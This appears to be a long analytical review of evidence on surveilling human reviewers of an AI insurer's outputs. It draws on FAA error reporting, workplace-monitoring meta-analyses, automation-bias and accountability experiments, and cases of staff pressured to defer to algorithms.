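A controller can also avoid errors by keeping aircraft further apart than the rules require. In 2000 the controllers' union told the DOT Office of Inspector General that its members might do this, for example by leaving 7 miles between aircraft when the minimum was 5. At the same speed, 29% fewer aircraft would pass per hour with that spacing. The union said these buffers caused delays.

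The evidence that controllers widened the gaps between aircraft to avoid alerts is only anecdotal. The auditors repeated the union's statement without measuring any gaps, and the union had an interest in making the penalties look harmful because it was negotiating with the FAA over how to treat errors. Reported errors fell by 36% between 1984 and 1987, after the centres got automatic detection. Wider spacing, better work by controllers, or changes in how managers classified events could all have contributed. Radar data from before and after the software arrived would be much better evidence, because gaps of just over 5 miles should have become less common if controllers were trying to avoid alerts.

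Wider spacing would also differ from wedging down a train's pedal, because it does keep aircraft apart. The closest equivalent at the insurer is a reviewer who rejects any draft that looks slightly odd, which involves the same trade-off as quicker flagging under a camera.

### A promise not to punish

In July 2008 the FAA began a non-punitive reporting scheme, in which staff report their own errors and are, within limits, protected from discipline. It modelled the scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), on one that airlines used for pilots. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) describes how it works:

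1. A controller files a report online.
2. An analyst removes the controller's name and links the report to any others about the same event.
3. A committee with one member each from FAA management, the union and the FAA's safety oversight service decides whether to accept the report. All three have to agree.
4. If they accept it, the FAA can't discipline the controller for the event. The committee can still recommend training.

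The scheme excludes gross negligence and illegal activity. By the end of 2011 it had collected more than 41,000 reports, some of which led to useful changes. For example, reports from a Chicago facility described poor communication about a runway shortened by construction, and the FAA then issued a national order to fix the problem.

The official count of operational errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA said this was mostly because people were reporting more. It attributed the increase partly to ATSAP and partly to new software that detected errors at terminal facilities.

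The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) concludes that part of the national increase in errors was real, which makes the rise less encouraging than the FAA's explanation implied. Errors also rose by 39% at the en-route centres, where software had been detecting them for years. The auditors also found that 147 of the additional errors came from Southern California, where the FAA's safety oversight service had withdrawn a waiver that let aircraft land closer together than usual, and routine landings made under the waiver were retroactively counted as errors.

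Subtracting the centres' figures from the national totals gives the errors at all other facilities, nearly all of them terminals:

| Reported errors | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| En-route centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| Other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

Without the reclassified landings, errors rose by about as much at facilities that relied mainly on human reports as at the centres. If the true number of errors grew at the same rate in both, better reporting explains little of the rise, but the rates may have differed. Managers at the centres also had to decide whether each alert was an error and who had caused it, so even their count could have risen because they became stricter. The auditors mention other changes that could have raised the count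 without any change in safety, such as better tools for replaying incidents and closer attention to whether pilots repeated instructions correctly.

### Why the count can't separate honesty from danger

The difficulty is that a count of reported errors combines two quantities:

reported errors = actual errors × share of errors reported

Suppose the insurer's reviewers miss 100 faults a month and later report 40 of them. The insurer then promises not to punish anyone for reporting, and also shortens shifts. Reviewers now miss 60 faults and report 80% of them, or 48. Reports have risen by 20% although missed faults have fallen by 40%. If the insurer had instead threatened to dismiss anyone with too many errors, reports might have fallen while the number of missed faults rose.

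The number of reported errors also depends on how an error is defined. In 2000, a gap of 4.9 miles counted as an error if the rule required 5. By 2008, the FAA counted an error only when aircraft had less than 90% of the required separation, and it put smaller losses in another category. In fiscal 2011 it reported 1,895 errors, almost the same as the year before, but it had decided that 157 takeoffs and landings near a disabled aircraft in Charlotte, North Carolina, were not incidents. Including them would have made the total about 9% higher than in fiscal 2010.

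Counting only the most serious errors can reduce the problem, because people may find these harder to ignore or explain away. The number in the FAA's most severe category rose from 37 in fiscal 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. This rise is worrying, and the FAA could not safely have dismissed it as the result of more honest reporting. But the numbers are small, and the Dallas-Fort Worth managers had hidden three errors in this category, so even these counts may be incomplete.

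### What the auditors disliked about the scheme

The DOT Office of Inspector General supported non-punitive reporting in principle but thought the FAA ran it too loosely. Its main complaint was that nobody checked many of the reports. About half of the reports on specific events described something missing from the FAA's official database. The committees did not ask the facility about these events, because doing so would reveal to managers that someone had made a mistake. The FAA refused to change this, saying confidentiality mattered more.

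The scheme also did little to correct individual weaknesses. In fiscal 2011 the committees assigned training in 108 of about 8,500 cases, or 1.3%. They turned down one training request for a trainee who had let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close, because the trainee had no history of poor performance. The trainee had been certified on a first control position for only eight days.

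The auditors worried that staff would come to see the scheme as an amnesty. Committees had accepted reports about controllers who fell asleep or watched videos on duty, which made those controllers immune from discipline. Of more than 28,000 reports about safety events, the committees had rejected only 8 under the gross negligence rule. They also sometimes ignored the 24-hour deadline for certain reports. A controller could therefore wait to see whether anyone had noticed an error, and report it only when discovery seemed likely.

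Immunity for someone who chose to watch a video is hard to defend, and a firm deadline would remove the reason to wait. But the FAA had a good argument for leaving some reports unchecked. If managers learned of errors that only the controller knew about, the controller might not report the next one. An unverified report can still show that a runway sign is confusing, even if it is useless for counting errors.

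The auditors also wanted the official count to include errors known only through ATSAP. The FAA replied that its new terminal software already caught the vast majority, but the auditors were not aware that it had ever compared the two sets of records. Such a comparison could show roughly how many errors both had missed. If the software finds 80 errors and staff report 50, with 40 errors in both sets, then staff have reported half of the errors that the software found. If they also report half of the rest, there were about 100 errors, and both sources missed about 10. However, staff are probably more likely to report an error if they expect the software to reveal it, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

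### The driver at Amagasaki

Fear of punishment may also distract people from their work. On 25 April 2005, a commuter train derailed on a curve in Amagasaki, near Osaka, Japan, killing 106 passengers and the driver. It had entered the curve at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h.

A few minutes earlier, the driver had overrun a station platform. He asked the conductor over the intercom to understate the distance, and the conductor radioed a much shorter overrun to the control centre. In their 2007 final report, Japan's official accident investigators said the driver probably braked late for the curve because he was listening to this conversation and thinking about how to excuse himself.

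When drivers made mistakes, the railway took them off their trains for retraining. The investigators thought that drivers could see this retraining as a punishment, and that fear of it may have led the driver to ask for a false report and to lose his concentration. The railway treated drivers who concealed a mistake even more harshly, but this evidently did not deter him.

The driver died, so the investigators had to infer what he was thinking from the radio traffic, the train's movements and the railway's practices. We also can't tell from one crash how often fear of retraining made other drivers more careful. But the crash does suggest a harm that wouldn't show up in counts of hidden errors. A reviewer who has just realised that she approved a bad refusal might be distracted from the next few drafts by worry about her supervisor's reaction.

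### When the aircraft records the mistake

Airline pilots have less chance to hide what they did, because modern airliners record hundreds of measurements throughout each flight. In flight-data monitoring, software searches these recordings for exceedances, such as too fast an approach or too hard a landing. Airlines differ in how they respond to the exceedances it finds.

In the United States, airlines can run voluntary programmes under FAA rules. Since 2001 the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement action against an airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. These programmes usually separate the data from pilots' names. Only a few trusted people, often including a representative of the pilots' union, can identify a crew and ask what happened. The airline can then learn, for instance, that many crews approach a certain runway too fast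 because controllers keep them high for too long.

Some airlines, including some in China, have instead fined or suspended pilots for exceedances. This may well reduce the number of hard landings, since pilots can't dispute the recording and have a reason to avoid another hard landing. But pilots can make a landing softer by floating further along the runway, which leaves them less room to stop. They may also be less willing to explain what went wrong if the explanation could cost them money.

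It would be hard to tell from the airlines' accident records which approach is safer, because accidents are rare and airlines that punish pilots may also differ in their training, aircraft and regulators. Exceedance counts would be a poor substitute, because pilots who could be fined would try to reduce whatever the airline counts. The case for de-identified data therefore rests mainly on what airlines can learn from it, and less on direct evidence that it prevents more accidents.

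### Does automatic detection solve the problem?

A supporter of surveillance could reply that this evidence justifies more of it, because people can't hide errors that software has already detected. Reported errors at the Dallas-Fort Worth facility rose from 2 to 36 in the six months after supervisors were required to check the recordings, and no promise of immunity was needed. Automatic detection at the centres also found errors that would probably have gone unreported at a terminal.

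This reply is largely right about detecting that something happened, but people still have to decide what an alert means. At the centres, staff misunderstood the procedure and failed to report some errors in which aircraft were 4.0 to 4.9 miles apart. The FAA discovered this only in August 1998, more than ten years after the software arrived. In 2012 it moved investigations from individual facilities to three regional offices, partly because of what had happened at Dallas-Fort Worth. This probably addressed misclassification more directly than extra software would have.

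Automatic detection can also find more than staff have time to examine. When extending it to terminal facilities, the FAA estimated that staff would have to review another 600 to 900 reports a day. About three days of these reports would exceed the national error count for fiscal 2010. The 16 investigators in the three regional offices looked only at cases in which aircraft had less than 70% of the required separation, so many less severe cases went unexamined.

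The software also doesn't explain why an error happened. Even when people investigated, half of the reports in the FAA's old database gave the cause as "inappropriate use of displayed data", which could mean that the controller was tired, badly trained or new to the job. The controller often knows more, but has little reason to volunteer an explanation that could lead to punishment. Even a facility that detected every error would therefore benefit from protecting people who explain their errors.

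The insurer can't detect errors as easily as the FAA, which can use radar to check whether aircraft are 5 miles apart, because no instrument can measure whether a refusal is justified. If software could reliably spot the faults that reviewers miss, the insurer could run it before the drafts went out. Until then, it will learn of many missed faults only if a customer complains, a second person rechecks the draft or the reviewer reports them. The reviewer probably won't report a fault she missed if she expects to be penalized for doing so.

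## Does surveillance cause stress, resentment and resignations?

The insurer's reviewer might work just as honestly under a camera and still find the job harder to bear. That would be bad for her, and it could also weaken oversight if stress made her less careful or if she left and a beginner replaced her. Psychologists have studied monitored workers since the 1980s, mainly in call centres and laboratories. On average these workers report somewhat more stress, and their performance hardly changes. How much they resent monitoring depends heavily on how the employer does it. There is very little evidence on whether monitoring makes them resign.

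### What the pooled studies found

Two recent meta-analyses combine the results of this research into averages. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 separate samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. A larger version, published in 2023, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people.

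Both teams report correlations. Zero means monitored and unmonitored people did not differ, and a positive number means monitored people had more of whatever the researchers measured. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

| | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
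| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | – |

These effects are small. If stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, where 50% would mean no difference. A correlation of 0.19 raises this to about 65%. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect may seriously harm people who are monitored at work for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but they did not follow anyone for that long.

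Neither meta-analysis found a clear overall gain in performance. The 2020 version of Ravid and colleagues' study found a small gain, 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19), when it counted only core tasks and left out things like helping colleagues. The larger 2023 version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) found that monitoring combined with feedback was associated with better performance, but Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 for the same combination, with an interval that included zero.

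Monitoring may affect performance in some workplaces even though the average is near zero. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of how much the studies truly differ implies that the correlation with performance in a particular workplace could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted 20 studies of performance, of which nine found an improvement, four a decline and seven no effect. In *The Invisible Eye?*, for example, call quality was better when call-centre workers were assessed more often. Siegel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monitored airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to meet.

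The studies also disagree on whether a camera is a good choice. In the 2020 version, monitoring that targeted the person, for instance by video or location tracking, was associated with better task performance (0.19), while monitoring of the work itself, such as typing speed, made no difference (0.01), which favours the camera. But Ravid and colleagues found that more invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance than less invasive monitoring (−0.22). That comparison used only six samples, and most of them measured behaviour such as helping colleagues. The insurer shouldn't put much weight on either result.

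### Is monitoring the cause of the stress?

Ravid and colleagues concluded that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes. The correlation between monitoring and stress was about the same whether employers monitored people to appraise them, for safety and administration, or for no stated reason. They found no studies of stress under monitoring meant purely for training, which could be an exception.

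Siegel and colleagues' results weaken the conclusion that monitoring causes stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in 21 samples from real workplaces, but 0.00 in 13 laboratory samples, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10. Laboratory researchers usually decide who is monitored, so they can attribute a difference in stress to the monitoring. Workplace researchers mostly compare people who are already monitored more or less, and those people's jobs may differ in other ways. For example, simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and it may be stressful even without monitoring.

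On the other hand, the tasks in the laboratory studies may have been too short and unimportant to cause much stress. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another, they folded paper aeroplanes. Nobody's wages depended on the result. Monitoring probably causes some stress in jobs where people have something to lose, but the workplace correlation may overstate how much.

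The same difficulty affects a finding that seems directly relevant to a camera with live alerts. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it gave none. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. These differences could be due to the setting rather than the feedback, because all the samples without feedback came from laboratories and all but one of those with feedback came from workplaces.

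### What an average can hide about rare faults

Most of the research on performance measured things like typing speed, corrected entries or the quality of phone calls. Siegel and colleagues checked quantity and quality separately and found that monitoring's correlation with each was −0.01. This is evidence that monitoring doesn't generally make people work faster but less carefully, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they notice something that goes wrong once in fifty times.

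Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, 20 of which are faulty. Under stress she catches 9 of the faulty drafts instead of 12, and she still wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. The share of drafts she handles correctly falls from 94.3% to 94.0%. A general measure of quality would barely change, although she now misses 11 faults instead of 8. An improvement of the same size would be just as hard to see. The laboratory experiments on vigilance are better evidence because they counted misses.

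Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which monitoring had a worse effect on performance when tasks were difficult, as social facilitation theory predicts. Siegel and colleagues say that monitoring may affect people differently when others depend on their work, as in healthcare, and that researchers have hardly studied such jobs. A sick customer depends in a similar way on the reviewer who decides whether she gets her money.

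### Autonomy, fairness and responsibility

One common explanation for the stress is that monitoring takes away people's control over how they work. The sociologist Robert Karasek theorized that demanding work does the most harm to people who have little freedom to decide how to do it. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring*, which deals with remote work, treats monitoring itself as a demand, because even feeling that someone may be watching pressures people to work as required. If the reviewer gets an alert whenever she looks up to think, she has lost some control over how she does the hardest part of her job.

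There is reasonable evidence for each half of this explanation, but less for the whole. Ravid and colleagues found that people under more invasive monitoring reported less autonomy than those under less invasive monitoring (−0.22, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.12). Their comparison of monitored and unmonitored people had only three samples and was inconclusive. On the effect of losing autonomy, *Association of work-time control with burnout and turnover intention* surveyed 4,745 workers in Korea about their control over their working time. Of the quarter with the most control, 2.2% were burnt out, compared with 7.3% of the quarter with the least. But the survey didn't cover whether monitoring had reduced anyone's control, and workers answered it only once, so it can't establish what caused the burnout.

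A second explanation is that people find monitoring unfair. Here the average is misleading. Ravid and colleagues found almost no difference in perceived fairness between monitored and unmonitored people (−0.04), yet large differences between kinds of monitoring:

| | Perceived fairness | Attitudes overall |
|---|---|---|
| More transparent monitoring | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.41) | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39) |
| More control for the worker over monitoring | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) |
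| More invasive monitoring | −0.16 (−0.29 to −0.02) | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) |

*The power of precision*, by Deng, Lu and colleagues, followed employees over several rounds of data collection and found that algorithmic monitoring improved their view of the organisation's fairness. That makes sense if they would otherwise be judged by a supervisor who favours her friends. A reviewer who catches many faults might likewise welcome a record of them, but she would have less reason to welcome a record of where she looked.

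These results are about what people think of monitoring. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, more transparent monitoring did not significantly improve performance (0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25), and too few studies had looked at whether it reduced stress to draw a conclusion. So the insurer has good reason to tell the reviewer what the camera records and who sees it, but should not expect this to help her catch more faults.

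The third explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. In 2021, management researchers led by Chase Thiel reported that this led them to break more rules. An employee may stop checking her own behaviour if someone else is checking it. This could be a particular problem for a reviewer, who must sometimes object to a draft when approving it would be easier. She might come to think that a draft is good enough if the camera has raised no alert.

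Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. This fits the idea that monitoring weakens responsibility, but Thiel's study is one of those they pooled, so the two findings aren't independent. The correlation could also arise because employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate, or because employers install more monitoring where people already break rules. Nearly all of the pooled studies took place in workplaces, where it is hard to tell whether the monitoring or the behaviour came first. The idea that monitoring weakens responsibility is plausible and worth testing on reviewers, but it has less support than the link between monitoring and stress.

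### A survey in which monitored employees did well

Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They surveyed 223 employees of internet finance companies in China, in jobs ranging from customer service to checking credit risks. The employees first rated how much their company used monitoring to help them develop and how much to prevent misconduct. In a later survey, they rated their own performance and confidence in their abilities.

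Both kinds of monitoring were associated with higher performance, partly because employees who reported more monitoring were also more confident. The researchers had expected preventive monitoring to lower performance. Some of these jobs resemble the reviewer's more than call-centre work does, so the result deserves some weight.

The main weakness is that employees rated themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "My work efficiency is very high". Someone who likes her job may rate both her employer's motives and her own work highly. A manager also helped to distribute the survey, which might have discouraged criticism even though the answers were anonymous. The study shows that employees can feel positive about monitoring, including monitoring meant to catch misconduct, but it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

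### Why truck drivers dislike the cameras

Cameras aimed at truck drivers are much closer to the insurer's plan than most office monitoring, and drivers strongly dislike them. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2023) reported an average approval of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. The score came from 650 drivers then using the cameras, according to J. J. Keller's *Can new ATRI research help improve low driver approval on driver-facing cameras?* (2023). Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did.

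Many long-distance drivers sleep in their trucks. CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras* reports that some told researchers and journalists that a camera in the cab is like a camera in their home. That objection would not apply to a reviewer in an office, though it might if she worked from her bedroom. Other complaints would apply more readily to reviewers. FleetOwner's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* (2023) lists confusion about how companies use the video and the use of video to highlight drivers' negligence.

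The survey could understate the dislike, because drivers who had already left a company over its cameras would not have been among the current users. ATRI thought drivers' limited experience with the cameras helped explain the low score, which suggests that approval might rise over time. A survey described by Automotive Fleet gives this a little support, since drivers with more experience of in-cab technology were more likely to see themselves as focused and safe. But if the drivers who hate cameras leave, those who remain will look more content even if nobody has changed their mind.

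Unions have taken up these objections. The Teamsters union and the delivery company UPS disagreed over driver-facing cameras while negotiating a new contract in 2023. *Türkiye*, published by the international union federation IndustriALL, reports on a 2026 survey of 665 Turkish metalworkers. In the same article, an IndustriALL official argues that collective agreements should guarantee transparency and a right to object. This demand is consistent with Ravid and colleagues' finding that people have better attitudes to monitoring when they know about it and have some control over it.

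Some fears about monitoring have less support. Before electronic logs became compulsory, many truck drivers worried that managers would use them to harass drivers, for instance by pressing a tired driver to use up her remaining hours. A US government survey did not support a link between the logs and harassment. This is evidence against the idea that managers abuse any data they get, but it is weaker evidence about cameras, since a log of driving hours gives a manager far less to criticise than a video of someone's face.

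### Do monitored people resign?

The ATRI survey measured drivers' approval of cameras, which doesn't show whether cameras make them quit. A driver who rates the camera 2 out of 10 may still keep her job because she needs the money or because every other company has cameras too. To find out whether cameras cause resignations, researchers would have to compare resignations before and after installation, or between similar workplaces with and without cameras.

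The closest measure in the available research is commitment, meaning people's attachment to their employer. Kalischko and Riedl counted nine results where monitoring reduced commitment, one where it increased commitment and four where it had no effect. But in the 2020 version of Ravid and colleagues' study, which accounts for the size of each effect, the average was −0.10, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.18. That interval is compatible with either a substantial loss of commitment or a small gain.

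The Walrus magazine article *Workplace surveillance is here, counting your mouse clicks and bathroom breaks* says the 2023 version linked surveillance to higher turnover. The 2020 version has no result for turnover, so an employer should check what the researchers measured before relying on this claim. Many studies ask people whether they intend to leave rather than tracking whether they do. In the Korean survey, 44.9% of the workers with the least control over their time were thinking of leaving, compared with 27.4% of those with the most. This gives some reason to expect more resignations if a camera greatly reduces people's control, but these figures don't show whether anyone resigned.

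Better data on cameras may come from trucking. In June 2026 ATRI asked fleets for safety figures from before and after they installed driver-facing cameras, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*. The study could help to show whether cameras make drivers resign if the fleets also supplied resignation figures and ATRI compared these with figures from fleets without cameras.

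The insurer is unlikely to learn from its own resignation rate whether the camera makes reviewers quit. Suppose 30% of its reviewers normally leave within a year, and the camera raises this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, it would need to compare about 350 reviewers with cameras to 350 without. A smaller employer could lose a tenth of its reviewers to the camera every year and be unable to distinguish this from chance. It could learn more by asking people why they are leaving, if they feel free to answer honestly.

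## What happens when people who review AI outputs are monitored?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how many faults people catch in AI outputs when they are monitored more or less closely, so the available evidence is indirect. Psychologists have tested whether people check an automated system more carefully when they expect to answer for their work, and journalists and researchers have described workplaces that measure how people work alongside algorithms. Both kinds of evidence suggest that what reviewers think they will have to answer for matters a great deal.

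### Answering for accuracy or for speed

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on how much people stop checking when a machine checks for them. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator in which they had to track a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

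Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Despite these errors, they handled more of the 100 events correctly than students without the aid (89 against 84), so an employer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed that they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

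In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a similar experiment in which some students expected to justify their performance afterwards. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions, but those held accountable for response speed or tracking the target showed no such improvement. This is the best evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. It also suggests that a reviewer who thinks her supervisor cares mainly about time per draft will not check more carefully just because someone is measuring her.

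In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance in an interview made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible for their work, so expecting an interview adds little. With only about 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a real effect.

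Later experiments add little. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss, had 52 students identify targets in a combat simulation with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. Even the better aid was far less reliable than the insurer's AI system, which is right 98% of the time, and people who see a machine fail every few minutes are constantly reminded to check it.

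In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published accountability experiments with people supervising automation, from 2000 and 2017, and noted that nobody knew how long the effects last. He then ran his own, in which 40 people shared resources with a computer agent in a simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards and half were told that no data was being collected, so the comparison is unusually close to one between monitored and unmonitored work. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment. People who expected the interview shared more with the agent, which changed both the person's score and the agent's, but Wilkins found no significant difference in their combined score. The participants weren't looking for the agent's mistakes, so the result is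 weak evidence about whether monitoring would help a reviewer catch more of them.

### What the supervisor wants to hear

Research on accountability between people helps explain why monitoring sometimes fails. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that for accountability to make people think more carefully, they must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience believes. It also helps if they answer for how they reached a decision rather than only for its outcome.

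In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock explained how accountability affects people's reasoning. People who don't know their audience's views have to anticipate objections, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. If they do know those views, they can avoid that effort by agreeing. If they have already made a decision they can't undo, they put most of their effort into defending it. Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

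The insurer's reviewer could easily end up in either of the worse situations. If her supervisor often says that the AI system is more consistent than people are, she knows what answer he would like, and the easiest way to satisfy him is to approve the draft. If he asks about a refusal a week after she approved it, she has a reason to defend it, even if the insurer still owes the customer money.

The 2000 experiment seems to conflict with this, since answering for accuracy helped and accuracy is an outcome. It may have helped because the students could always find the right answer by looking at a gauge, so they only needed to want to be right. A reviewer who wants to be right about an ambiguous insurance policy may still not know how to check. The students also expected to explain themselves to someone and had no obvious way to please that person except by performing well.

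The advantage of process accountability may also be smaller at work than in the laboratory. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most experiments did not tell participants what counted as a good process, so participants had to think hard about what they could defend. Employers usually do specify a process, and workers can then follow it whether or not it suits the case. A gaze rule is an extreme example, because the reviewer knows that the required process is to keep her eyes on the screen.

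Patil and colleagues also suspect that participants in the process condition felt more respected. They typically expected an interviewer to ask about their reasoning, whereas some participants in the outcome condition got only a bonus for good results. If respect explains part of the benefit, a camera that makes reviewers feel suspected of laziness may not bring the same benefit.

Answering for outcomes has some advantages too. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, it improved performance on tasks that required people to judge a case as a whole, but worsened performance on simple analytical ones. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe how both process and outcome accountability can go wrong for intelligence analysts. Process rules can turn into rituals, and analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous. But analysts who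 answer only for results can improve their scores by making easier predictions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". Tetlock and Mellers also warn that if analysts are already about as accurate as the evidence allows, more pressure for good outcomes may only shift their tolerance for one kind of error or the other. The reviewer's response criterion would then change without any gain in her sensitivity.

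Professionals, like students, can try to please the people they answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Making them accountable sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who have to justify a decision to outsiders will consider how those outsiders regard the algorithm's advice, which can make the decision worse. At the insurer, a reviewer might approve a doubtful refusal because "the system recommended it" seems easier to defend than "I thought the system was wrong".

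### When it pays to defer to the machine

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a model of this choice. A person can accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work out her own. She gains a reward if the final answer is right and pays a penalty if it is wrong. If she wants to maximise her expected payoff, she should accept the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(she is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

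Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 5 points, the effort is as bad for her as losing 1 point, and she would be right 90% of the time on her own. The last term is 1 ÷ 10, so she should accept the answer of any AI system that is right at least 80% of the time. It is therefore rational for her to defer to a system that is right 85% of the time, even though her own judgement is better, because the small gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort to her.

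Surveillance can change the costs in this model. If her employer starts to detect more missed faults and the penalty for any wrong decision rises to 15, she should defer only to a system that is right at least 85% of the time. But suppose instead that her supervisor blames her more for mistakes she makes when she relies on her own judgement. The model in the paper doesn't include this, but it is easy to add. If such a mistake costs an extra 5 points, the threshold falls to 75%:

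| What a wrong decision costs her | She defers if the AI is right at least |
|---|---|
| 5 points in every case | 80% of the time |
| 15 points in every case | 85% of the time |
| 5 points if she accepted the AI's answer, 10 if she relied on her own | 75% of the time |

The third row is an example of defensive behaviour, in which a worker chooses the action that best protects her from blame, even when it isn't best for the task.

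Holstein and colleagues then tested whether people would think for themselves if they were paid to. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI system's answer and chose whether to accept it or classify the image themselves. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. A second earned less per correct answer but got a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A third could get a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI system had low confidence.

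| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

When every image carried a bonus, people chose to solve 87% of them, up from about half, but their accuracy did not improve. Some admitted that they had already agreed with the AI system and chose to solve the image only for the money. The middle row probably overstates this gaming, since someone who honestly works out an answer will often agree with an AI system that is right. Still, a manager who counted independent decisions would have wrongly concluded that review had improved greatly.

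The bonus for uncertain images looks better, especially where people were usually more accurate than the AI system: accuracy there was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% without a bonus. However, people who could get this bonus finished fewer images and reported more mental effort. The differences in accuracy are also less certain than they look, because each group had only 60 people and the very low p-values seem to depend on how the researchers weighted the data. Nobody watched the participants, so the experiment is evidence about rewards, not surveillance.

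### Clerks and case managers who kept to the algorithm

Polish employment offices began using an algorithm in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered each person's answers to a set of questions and could change the resulting profile. According to a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in only about 0.6% of cases. The reasons they gave included lack of time, belief that the process was objective, and fear of repercussions from their supervisors.

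This low rate doesn't prove that the clerks reviewed badly, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. But if the algorithm put even 5% of people in the wrong group, clerks corrected at most about one in eight of its mistakes. It is also unclear how much of the low rate was due to fear. A clerk with no time to reconsider a profile would approve it even if her supervisor never looked at her decisions. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for it.

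naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, apparently put explicit pressure on staff to agree with its algorithm, nH Predict. The algorithm estimated how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target could face discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager who kept one patient longer would have to send another home early.

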